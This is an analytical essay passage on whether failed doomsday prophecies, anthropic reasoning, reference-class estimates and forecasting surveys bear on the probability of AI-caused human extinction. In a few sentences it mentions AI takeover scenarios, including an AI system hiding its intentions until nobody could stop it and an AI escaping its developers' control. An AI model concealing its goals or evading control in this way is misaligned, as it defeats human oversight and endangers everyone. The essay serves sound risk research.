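A sceptic can compare the AI warning with predictions of the end of the world instead of with panics about novels and railways. People have made such predictions for at least two thousand years, and the world hasn't ended. Those predictions were as drastic as the AI warning, so nobody can dismiss the comparison because they claimed a smaller harm.

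### The failed-prophecy argument

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. He imagined a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in a hundred or two hundred years, perhaps in twenty. If people aren't ready, they will die or suffer something worse. If they are, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thought that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have this form.

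He gave almost no weight to such arguments, because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts would not change his view much either, since the experts tend to belong to the community that makes the claim. He later added that doubting messianic claims about AI is no reason to be complacent about it.

The record he had in mind is long. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse* starts with Simon bar Giora, a rebel leader in first-century Judea whose victories over the Romans raised hopes that he would bring on the Messianic Age. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, describes how the author Hal Lindsey convinced many Americans that the founding of Israel in 1948 had begun a countdown to the return of Christ, probably in the late 1980s.

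Human Progress makes a secular version of the argument, treating Ehrlich and Yudkowsky as the same type of failed prophet. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked, "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you conclude that your reason was wrong? The question is fair to anyone who gave a date, as Ehrlich did. But Yudkowsky deliberately gives none, as Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium. An undated warning has no deadline to miss, so a sceptic should not count it as a failure. However, its supporters can't count the passing years as evidence for it either.

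### Whether religious prophecies belong in the comparison

Several of Briggs's readers objected to his choice of reference class. One offered three other warnings: a physicist in 1942 who says atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province, and a scout who tells the Aztec emperor in 1519 that strangers have arrived in giant boats. The scout is a good match for the man in Briggs's story, since a small group with far better technology did arrive and destroy the empire. But the reader picked all three knowing how they turned out, which is the fault Alexander found in the coffee story. Briggs replied that he meant a narrower class, claims that a god-like being is coming and will bring paradise or death depending on what we do first.

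The same reader asked how many independent claims of that kind there have been. Most of the familiar ones come from Christianity and Judaism, and a hundred preachers who all relied on the Book of Revelation are closer to one mistaken source than to a hundred. So counting failed prophecies greatly overstates the evidence.

Landau-Taylor instead contrasts Christian movements before modern times, which expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, with modern prophets, who expect technology to destroy society. This distinction fits warnings about nuclear war and pollution well, but it fits warnings about AI less well. Yudkowsky says that a superhuman machine would exterminate humanity by default, but would create a permanent utopia if researchers got its goals exactly right on the first attempt. The resemblance that Briggs noticed is therefore real, and stronger for AI than for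 other secular warnings.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, argues that anyone who predicts an apocalypse should show how their prediction differs from earlier ones and why the difference makes it more credible. Climate scientists meet this standard because 10 of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2000 matched the warming that followed. AI researchers don't, according to the essay, because they have so often overpromised. A 1973 British report described widespread disappointment with the field, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after the government had spent $850 million on it.

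The test is good, but the essay applies it to the wrong prediction. Those failures show that AI researchers have been bad at predicting when capable machines would arrive, and they are weak evidence of what such machines would do. The essay also borrows from the scholar Robert Geraci, who compared AI enthusiasts to early Jewish and Christian believers because both looked forward to perfect new bodies in a better world. That comparison applies to people who warn of extinction only if they also expect paradise.

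Some people who fear AI prefer to count only warnings that had wide expert support. *Memetic Judo #1*, a collection of replies to sceptics, lists four: Malthusian famine, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. It judges the famine warning false and the others real or probably real threats that people have so far averted. The contributor admits to working from memory. More seriously, the list describes the real threats as threats to human existence, but the chemists who warned about ozone did not predict extinction. Expert warnings have a good record if we count any serious harm, but no expert warning of extinction has come true.

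### What survivors must see

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs on the same forum, argues that we live in a world that didn't end because we couldn't live in any other. "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job", the blogger wrote. Survivors will always find that every past prediction of extinction has failed, even if the people who made them were usually right.

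The blogger took the idea from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, which applies it to natural disasters. Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the probability that a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, happened in some past period. Q is the probability that humanity survives it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

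P(catastrophe given that we exist) = P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, the probability of a giant eruption, P, is 0.5 and the probability of surviving it, Q, is 0.1. Among 2,000 planets like the Earth, an eruption would strike 1,000 and spare life on 100 of those. That leaves 1,100 inhabited planets, of which only 100, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times higher. This ratio, which they call the overconfidence parameter, grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

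They named the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. They point out that no geologist could find traces of a 100-kilometre-wide asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, so the absence of such traces does not mean that these impacts are extremely rare. The shadow is supposed to affect uncertain hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mostly from traces on Earth. They concentrated on asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares, and mentioned AI only as an example of a risk with a human cause. The blogger extended the model from eruptions to warnings.

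### The coin and the tile

A commenter under the blogger's post could not see how the last step followed. Suppose you flip a biased coin hundreds of times. If it lands heads at least once, somebody may paint a blue tile red, with probability 1 − Q. The coin stands for the danger and the red tile for extinction. People who end up with a blue tile will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias predicts. But anyone estimating that bias should count the heads and ignore the tile, because the bias affects the tile only through the heads.

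For example, suppose half of the planets have a 10 percent risk of eruption and the other half a 50 percent risk. Life still survives one eruption in ten.

| | Low-risk planets | High-risk planets |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| Eruption, life survives | 10 | 50 |
| Eruption, life ends | 90 | 450 |

A geologist who finds no eruption in her planet's past should think the odds are 900 to 500 that the planet is low-risk. A geologist who finds one should think the odds are 5 to 1 that her planet is high-risk. Both odds would be the same if eruptions killed nobody, so the deaths make no difference to what either geologist should conclude.

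The table still shows the shadow, since eruptions struck 30 percent of the planets but only 60 of the 1,460 with survivors, or 4 percent, have one in their past. The argument for a correction leaves out that survivors also tend to live on safer planets. Of the planets with survivors, 910 are low-risk and 550 are high-risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another post on the forum, reports that the two effects "precisely cancel".

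The blogger wasn't persuaded and imagined an assassin who kills everyone about to flip more heads than average. The survivors would know that their counts were too low. They would be right, but the assassin has to know the coin's real bias to tell who is above average, so being alive gives survivors information that their flips do not. An eruption, by contrast, has the same nine-in-ten chance of ending life whether eruptions are common or rare, so surviving one gives no further information about how common they are.

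The fullest published criticism is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thomas imagines Jack, who studies the Earth's eruptions from Earth, and Jill, who studies them from Mars, where none could have killed her. Jill can obviously treat the Earth's quiet past as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence about the Earth, but he could not have observed an eruption that would have killed him. Thomas argues that this difference doesn't matter, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on what other evidence we could have had.

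He thinks a familiar example has misled people. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch no small fish, so she can't learn from her catch how many there are. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, our being here is evidence about how dangerous the past was. Even if every eruption were fatal, he says, a long history without one would be evidence that eruptions are unlikely, just as a thousand tails in a row would be evidence that a coin is biased.

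Thomas also examined a method that Max Tegmark and Bostrom used in 2005 to avoid the supposed bias when estimating how often disasters sterilise a whole region of space. If such disasters were frequent, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95 percent confidence that the disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas's method, which does not correct for the supposed bias, gives 4.5 billion years, so the dispute changes this estimate by less than a factor of two.

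### Twelve dangers and three answers

The cancellation assumes that a safer past made our existence more likely. One might doubt this if the universe contains a great many inhabited planets, since there would then be survivors somewhere however dangerous planets were. Similarly, nobody infers from the Earth's mild climate that mild climates are common, because most planets are too hot or too cold for life.

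Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and have two main rival rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some narrower group of them. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who might have existed, so a theory becomes more probable if it predicts more people in your position.

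Suppose humanity has survived twelve independent dangers that prompted extinction warnings. If each had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve was 0.99 to the 12th power, or about 0.89. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was 0.9 to the 12th power, or about 0.28. If 1,000 planets like ours faced the same dangers, about 886 would survive at the lower risk and 282 at the higher.

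Under the self-indication assumption, survival favours the lower risk by 3.1 to 1, because there are 886 planets' worth of survivors at that risk and 282 at the higher one. Under the self-sampling assumption, the result depends on which group we treat ourselves as sampled from. If the group includes people who lived before the dangers, and each planet has as many people before as after, then survivors are 47 percent of everyone at the lower risk and 22 percent at the higher, which favours the lower risk by 2.1 to 1. If the group includes only people who live after all twelve dangers, everyone in it has survived at either risk, so survival favours neither.

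Someone who starts out thinking the two risks are equally likely would give a thirteenth danger a 5.5 percent chance of killing everyone. The last column shows how that figure changes.

| Rule | Odds in favour of the lower risk | Chance that the higher risk is correct | Estimate for a thirteenth danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, survivors only | 1 to 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| Self-sampling, people before and after | 2.1 to 1 | 32% | 3.9% |
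| Self-indication, or Thomas's view | 3.1 to 1 | 24% | 3.2% |

Thomas reaches the conclusion in the last row without using either rule. He thinks our confidence should match known chances in ordinary situations, and that our reasoning about a coin should not depend on how many people will exist if it lands heads. This avoids a well-known problem with the self-indication assumption, which implies that a philosopher should bet on a theory that predicts vastly more people even after experiments have favoured its rival by a thousand to one.

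The first row applies only if the universe is very large and the group leaves out everybody who lived before the dangers. If ours is the only inhabited planet and the group includes earlier people, survival also counts in full under the self-sampling assumption. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives a Cold War example in which humanity's chance of surviving was either 1 percent or 90 percent, with both initially equally plausible. Since we survived, we should put the probability of the 1 percent case at about 1.1 percent. Bostrom himself has argued that we should trust a conclusion like the anthropic shadow only if it holds for different choices of group, and the shadow doesn't. I would therefore count survival in full or nearly in full, but the table shows how little difference that makes.

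 Twelve is also a generous number, since few of the fourteen earlier warnings were independent claims of extinction that anyone has tested.

### Dangers that leave witnesses

The dispute over the anthropic shadow concerns only disasters that leave no survivors. If railways had driven their passengers mad, asylum records would have shown it, so the failure of social-harm claims is ordinary evidence against the people who made them. Someone who fears AI can still object that those claims were about a different harm, but cannot argue that nobody would have been left to notice if one had been correct.

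Most collapses would leave witnesses too. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving it. By the formula in *Anthropic Shadow*, 47 percent of survivors would have the catastrophe in their past, and the overconfidence parameter would be less than 1.06. Even by the paper's reasoning, then, we can learn something from having avoided nuclear war if, as most experts now think, such a war would leave survivors. People sometimes deny this on the grounds that a war would have left nobody to ask.

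People can also see when religious prophecies fail. Everyone would have noticed the return of Christ in the 1980s, and Simon bar Giora's followers would have noticed the Messianic Age. The same is true of half of the claim that Briggs described. If god-like beings had brought paradise to people who prepared for them, those people could report it, and there are no such reports.

Near misses are the most useful evidence because they can raise or lower an estimate of the risk. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Such episodes give good reason to think that nuclear war was more likely than its absence suggests.

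An absence of near misses is reassuring for the same reason. One reader of the blogger's post thought the shadow was a weak argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes because, as far as scientists can tell, few if any have come close to killing everyone. Suppose that each of the twelve dangers was three times as likely to kill between a tenth and nine-tenths of humanity as to kill everyone. If each had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance that survivors would have seen no such partial disaster is under 1 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it is 69 percent. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity, which favours the lower risk by about 90 to 1, even for someone who doesn't count survival itself as evidence.

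The figure of three is invented, and it would be wrong for some dangers. Bombs can destroy one city or a thousand, but a collider that started converting the Earth into strange matter would destroy all of it. People disagree about whether there would be visible warnings before an AI catastrophe. The takeover that Cotra describes has several stages, and people could notice the early ones, as they noticed the break-in of July 2026. But if a system hid its intentions until nobody could stop it, there would be no partial disasters to count.

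The case against the refuted accident warnings doesn't depend on humanity's survival either. Physicists know that a nuclear bomb cannot ignite the air because they measured how nitrogen behaves, and they could have learned this even if nobody had ever exploded one.

### How much the record can show

If survival counts fully as evidence, the record is strong evidence against high risks and almost none against low ones. If each of the twelve dangers had carried a 33 percent risk of extinction, the figure Alexander gave for an existential catastrophe from AI, humanity would have had less than a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. Any risk above about 22 percent each would have left it less than a 5 percent chance. But at 1 percent each the chance of survival would have been about 89 percent, and at 0.1 percent each about 99 percent, so no one could tell those two risks apart from the record.

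The choice of rule therefore matters most to people who start out thinking that extinction warnings are often right. Suppose someone assumes that every such danger carries the same risk of extinction, and considers 1, 10 and 50 percent equally plausible values for it. Before taking into account that humanity survived twelve earlier dangers, she expects a thirteenth to kill everyone with probability 20 percent. If survival counts fully as evidence, her estimate falls to about 3 percent, because a 50 percent risk each time would have left humanity one chance in 4,096 of surviving all twelve. If survival counts for nothing, her estimate stays at 20 percent until she looks for disasters that left survivors.

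Alexander could answer that AI is much more dangerous than the other twelve, and nothing in the record would contradict him.

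## Estimates from comparisons that do involve extinction

Panics over railways and comics cannot show how often something new kills everyone, so we need cases in which a species died out or a large share of humanity died. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects such comparisons for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly all mental work. He used them to form a prior, a starting estimate that he expected readers to adjust after weighing the technical arguments. His priors for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons readers trust and how they average them.

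### What humans did to other species

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to a comparison that people who fear AI often make, with the animals that lost out when humans arrived. He turned it into a number in four steps:

1. He looked up how many species died out. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, disappeared between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago as humans spread. Of the mammal species alive today, about 16 percent could be gone within a century.
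2. He allowed for the possibility that humans are an exception. As far as he knew, none of the other seven great apes had ever wiped out another species, so he also divided each figure by eight, and in some versions by 450, the number of primate species. That cuts the 50 percent to 6.25 or 0.11 percent.
3. He converted thousands of years into fifty. Humans did almost no damage in their first fifty years, but an AI might think much faster. He gave half the weight to a rate of zero and half to the full rate, on the assumption that an AI could do as much computing in fifty years as all human brains had done by the time the animals died out.
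4. He averaged the results, along with some figures on mammals that people had introduced to islands. The average was 6.7 percent over fifty years, from individual estimates between 0 and 67 percent.

The second step is the most doubtful. The worry about AI is about a newcomer far more capable than everything around it. Gorillas were never in that position, so their good record is weak evidence of what such a newcomer would do. Freitas-Groff concedes that humans may be a special case because they are the most intelligent species. But the 50 percent figure is for large animals that bred slowly, and humans are far more numerous and widespread than giant sloths were.

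In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains that predators seldom wipe out their prey because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans escaped both limits because they reached the Americas and Australia suddenly and could eat many other things. Freitas-Groff reports that 62 to 80 percent of megafauna died out on those continents, against 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had evolved alongside people. A changing climate probably added to the losses.

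An AI system could also arrive suddenly, and it would not need humans for food. But Steinhardt adds that a newcomer can wipe out its victims only if it doesn't depend on them to spread, and today's AI depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations. An AI that killed everyone now would soon stop working, though this protects us only until machines can do those jobs.

### Asteroids, inventions and recalled cars

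Freitas-Groff used published estimates of the yearly chance of extinction from asteroids, exploding stars, bioterrorism, nuclear war and several other dangers. The highest was about 1 in 90,000 for bioterrorism, which comes from fitting a curve to past attacks and reading off the chance of eight billion deaths. The weighted average for all the dangers was 0.005 percent over fifty years, or about 1 in 19,000. He thought this was probably too low for AGI because an AI pursuing a goal, unlike an asteroid, might hunt down the last survivors.

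His next comparison comes closest to the sceptic's own argument. He went through a list of historic inventions, picked those that somebody at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, and noted that none had. He started from what statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to having already seen half a case of extinction and half a case of survival. After n inventions that did not kill everyone, the estimate is:

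chance for the next invention = 0.5 / (1 + n)

Counting nine distinct kinds of threatening invention gives an estimate of 5 percent. Counting every invention separately raises n to about 81 and lowers the estimate to 0.6 percent. A third way of counting gave 6.3 percent, and his weighted average was 3.9 percent. Using the twelve dangers from the earlier survival calculation would give 3.8 percent.

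Adding forty consumer panics from the sceptic's list to the twelve inventions would raise n to 52 and lower the estimate by three-quarters, to 0.9 percent, but Freitas-Groff's rule for choosing inventions excludes such cases.

The starting point affects the estimate even more than the list of inventions does. Someone who began with a hundredth of a case of extinction instead of half a case would get about 0.1 percent from the same nine inventions. Freitas-Groff says his figure is too high because of its starting point and because it ignores how long humanity has existed.

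He trusted two other comparisons much less. The first, with defective products, gave an average of 2.3 percent, which combines the 58.5 percent of car models that their makers recall within fifty years with the chance of dying from recalled meat, about 2 in 10 billion. The second, with accidents involving existing AI systems, gave 0.07 percent. He got that figure by fitting curves to the numbers of deaths and estimating how likely eight billion deaths would be, but he warned that none of the curves passed a test of fit.

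His ordinary average across these classes was about 4 percent, and his geometric mean was about 0.03 percent. The largest figures dominate the ordinary average, while very small figures pull down the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. If two comparisons give 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000, for instance, the ordinary average is about 5 percent and the geometric mean about 0.1 percent.

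### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of what humans now control would pass to AGI. He based his estimates on the share of land that humans occupy, the share of wealth and spending that governments and companies account for, the share of work that machines could automate, and the share of major inventions that transformed the world. The estimates ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent, far above his figures for extinction. This gap is to be expected, because newcomers and large organisations have taken over resources many times, while humans have never gone extinct.

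Freitas-Groff counts government spending toward a "takeover" even when voters chose it, and automated work even when the owner can turn the machine off. He notes that a takeover in this sense could in theory be good for humanity. His figures of 16 to 26 percent are therefore not estimates of the chance that AI will escape its developers' control.

### Disasters that killed a large share of humanity

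Steinhardt began with lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. That is a rate of about 2 percent a year. Events twice as deadly were roughly half as common, so he put events that kill 10 percent at a tenth of that rate, 0.2 percent a year. That gives about a 5 percent chance of such an event within 25 years.

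He then added 10 percentage points for AI because it shares features with past causes of disaster. It can copy itself and adapt, as germs do, and it may be able to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. He accepted that earlier inventions without those features had not caused such disasters, and counted that in AI's favour. The 10 points are his own judgement rather than a count, and they concern the death of a tenth of humanity, which this report classes as a collapse claim.

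Killing the last tenth of humanity must be much harder than Steinhardt's line implies, at least for the disasters of the past. Extended to the death of everyone, the line gives a chance of 0.02 percent a year, or 1 percent over fifty years. At that yearly rate, our species would have had practically no chance of surviving the 200,000 years or more that it has existed.

The long survival of humans gives a much lower limit for the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, cites an estimate from the history of the genus *Homo* that puts this risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. The estimate is open to the usual dispute about what survivors can infer from having survived, and some researchers also doubt that it holds for a modern civilization that depends on fragile supply chains.

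ÓhÉigeartaigh finds few causes that could kill everyone on their own. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could do it. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could, and he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He writes that even several disasters together would be unlikely to kill everyone, because total extinction is "a very high bar". He takes engineered pathogens and AI more seriously, but the estimates for them rest mostly on experts' judgement.

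The philosopher Toby Ord made one of the best-known sets of such judgements. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, so his figure covers more than extinction. Judgements of the same danger can differ widely, and other researchers had called the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens "extremely low". Ord's estimates are tiny for hazards with a long record and large for those without one, which fits two explanations. New technologies may really be more dangerous than volcanoes, or people may guess high when nothing constrains the guess.

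### Why the answers differ by a factor of a thousand

| Comparison | What counts as the harm | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, in Freitas-Groff | Everyone dies | 0.005% in 50 years |
| Natural hazards, in ÓhÉigeartaigh | Everyone dies | Below 0.006% in 50 years |
| AI accidents so far, in Freitas-Groff | Everyone dies | 0.07% in 50 years |
| Defective products, in Freitas-Groff | A recall or a customer's death | 2.3% per product |
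| Threatening inventions, in Freitas-Groff | Everyone dies | 3.9% in 50 years |
| Wars, famines and epidemics, in Steinhardt | A tenth of humanity dies | 5% in 25 years |
| A more capable species, in Freitas-Groff | Another species dies out | 6.7% in 50 years |
| A more capable species, organisations, automation and inventions, in Freitas-Groff | AI controls resources | 16–26% on average |

Freitas-Groff's figure for a more capable species is about 1,240 times his figure for known threats. Part of the gap exists because large asteroids rarely arrive, which makes their yearly risk tiny, while the species comparison starts when the new species is already there. His average chance of extinction once the event has happened is 8.9 percent for a new species and 0.12 percent for the other threats, a ratio of about 73.

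Most of the remaining gap comes from whether the danger persists. Asteroids and gamma-ray bursts strike once and leave survivors to recover. Humans kept hunting and clearing land for thousands of years, wherever the animals went. These comparisons can't settle whether an advanced AI would behave more like an asteroid or a hunter, which is a technical question about its goals.

The rows of the table a person can use then depend on the harm they claim. Someone who warns that AI will kill a tenth of humanity can cite wars and famines, which have happened often. Someone who warns that it will control most of the economy can cite governments. Someone who warns that it will kill everyone has to rely on hazards that have never done so, or on extinctions of other species. The same AI system can therefore seem a thousand times more dangerous under one comparison than under another, before anyone examines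 the system.

### The case against using any of these figures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they list three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: cite similar past cases, as car insurers do, use a reliable theory, or point to a good forecasting record. Astronomers combine the first two when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones.

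For extinction by AI, they argue, the first way fails because it is "an event like no other". They accept that no reference class is ever exactly right and that uniqueness comes in degrees. But animal extinctions and deadly accidents cannot show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty lies there. This is a strong objection to the species comparison in particular, because Freitas-Groff counts time from the appearance of superhuman AGI. Reading his 6.7 percent as a probability for 2070 assumes that such a system existed by about 2020, which it didn't. A reader who wants a probability for 2070 should multiply his figure by the chance that the system arrives in time.

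Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the third way fails because a good record on ordinary questions cannot show skill at judging rare disasters. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent, and so overstates smaller risks. If each forecasts a different set of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one scored higher under a common scoring rule.

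The number is that large partly because of how the example is set up. Roughly 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and roughly 1,000 if they answered only questions about events with a true probability below 1 percent. A tournament on rare events could therefore reveal the fault, but it wouldn't show that skill at predicting floods or coups carries over to AI.

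Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to err on the high side.

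One reply is that if nobody can justify 10 percent, nobody can justify one in a million either, and a government that ignores the danger is also relying on a guess. Freitas-Groff responds to the usual complaint about "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with its own favourite. He thinks that laying out many comparisons is still useful because it shows which ones a person needs to reach a given answer. To get above 50 percent from his tables, for instance, a reader has to rely almost entirely on the megafauna figures. The tables cannot show that doing so is wrong.

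*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and proposes dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence. But dismissing a forecast leaves the question open, and anyone who then treats the chance of the predicted event as zero is making a more confident forecast than the one they dismissed.

### Forecasters and AI researchers

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament, which Tetlock helped organise. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, tried to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median estimate was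 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

The Institute then brought together 22 people, some sceptical and some concerned, to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but one of the best they found would have narrowed the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from views of the world that go beyond AI.

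When the Institute asked about harm from AI over the next thousand years, counting very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group gave 40. The 160-fold disagreement nearly disappeared when the question covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. This suggests that the sceptics saw serious risks from AI but mainly doubted that it would destroy humanity this century.

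Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that about a 2 percent chance by 2025, and the AI experts about 9 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This weakens any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on slow progress, but it doesn't show how dangerous a capable system would be.

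AI researchers as a whole have given higher figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, run by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023 and published in 2024. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The phrase "equally bad" also covers permanent loss of control, so the results cannot be compared directly with a forecast of extinction alone.

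### Counting the ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the danger without using past cases at all. They argue that humanity has four main ways to survive:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- With alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
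- With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each on the condition that the earlier ways have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people:

| Chance that each way works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
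|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their figures differ only ninefold on each row. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and conclude that the danger is at least 5 percent. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of saving us must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75 percent chance to stay below 5 percent.

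An advantage of this method is that critics can dispute each row. A sceptic who says only that people also panicked about trains has not explained which of the four ways to survive will work. But the rows are judgements too, and the total depends on how many there are. Adding a fifth way to survive with a 50 percent chance of working, such as a catastrophe from which some people recover, would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent and bring it below 5 percent.

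However, the fifth way would not always count as survival. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as "destroyed" if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or can no longer make meaningful choices, and they look ahead a few thousand years. Their 5 percent is therefore compatible with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100.

The conditions matter as well. Suppose a reader thinks either the pessimist or the strong optimist is right about every row, and finds the two equally likely. Her average for each row is 50 percent, the same as the moderate optimist's figure, but her chance of destruction is about 33 percent, the average of 65.6 and 0.01 percent. If the first way failed, she would have good reason to think the pessimist was right about the other three.

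## How the size of the claimed harm changes the evidence required

Published probabilities of extinction from AI range from a small fraction of a percent to tens of percent, and the record of past panics can lead a reader to favour the low end. Even a low probability doesn't settle whether to ignore the warning, because people sensibly guard against many things that probably won't happen. A claim of greater harm is less likely to be true, but it also justifies action at a lower probability.

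### The larger claim is never the more probable

An AI system that killed everyone would also have killed at least a tenth of humanity and done serious harm, so extinction can't be more probable than either of those lesser outcomes. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction rule in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, and they showed how easily people break it. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, 0.47 percent on average against 0.14 percent, although its question covered only some of the ways relations could be suspended.

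A detailed account of an AI takeover can mislead in the same way. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Detailed accounts of good outcomes have the same weakness.

By the conjunction rule, AI can't be more likely to cause extinction than to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but the rule doesn't determine how much less likely extinction is. An AI that could kill a tenth of humanity, and kept trying, might well be able to kill the rest, in which case the two probabilities would be close. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, between five and six times their figure for extinction.

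The words "at least" matter because collapse, in the strict sense, requires that some people survive, so extinction is not a special case of it. The rule also can't be used to rank extinction against loss of control, since either could happen without the other.

### When a precaution pays

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for uncertain warnings, which is to take protective action if the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If boarding up a shop costs $500 and would prevent $10,000 of storm damage, the owner should do it when the chance of a storm is above 5 percent. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson.

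Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the rule needs a third number:

precaution pays if probability > cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

A precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a 100-unit loss has an expected benefit greater than its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2 percent. For a loss of 100,000 units, the threshold is 0.002 percent. The table also varies the precaution's cost and how much it reduces the risk.

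| Cost | Loss | Share of the risk removed | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Half | 2% |
| 1 | 100,000 | Half | 0.002% |
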